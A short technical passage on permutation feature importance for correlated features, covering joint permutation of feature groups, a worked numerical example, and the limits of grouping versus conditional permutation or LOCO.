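$$2\,\text{Var}(\beta_1X_1 + \beta_2X_2).$$

In the ten-feature formula with $\rho = 0.9$, the joint score of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 0.63, well above the 0.375 of $x_{10}$, which ranks first when we shuffle features one at a time. Hooker and Mentch note that we can't recover a joint score from single-feature scores. If $x_2$ had a coefficient of −1, the pair would score only 0.036, because the two effects nearly cancel in real data.

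Grouping correlated features requires no retraining and no model of the features. It prevents extrapolation only if each group is nearly independent of the rest, and if every feature in a table is correlated with the others, the only group that qualifies may be all of them. Grouping also doesn't rank the features within a group. Conditional permutation or LOCO can, but near-duplicates will then all score close to zero, and sampling noise may determine their order.
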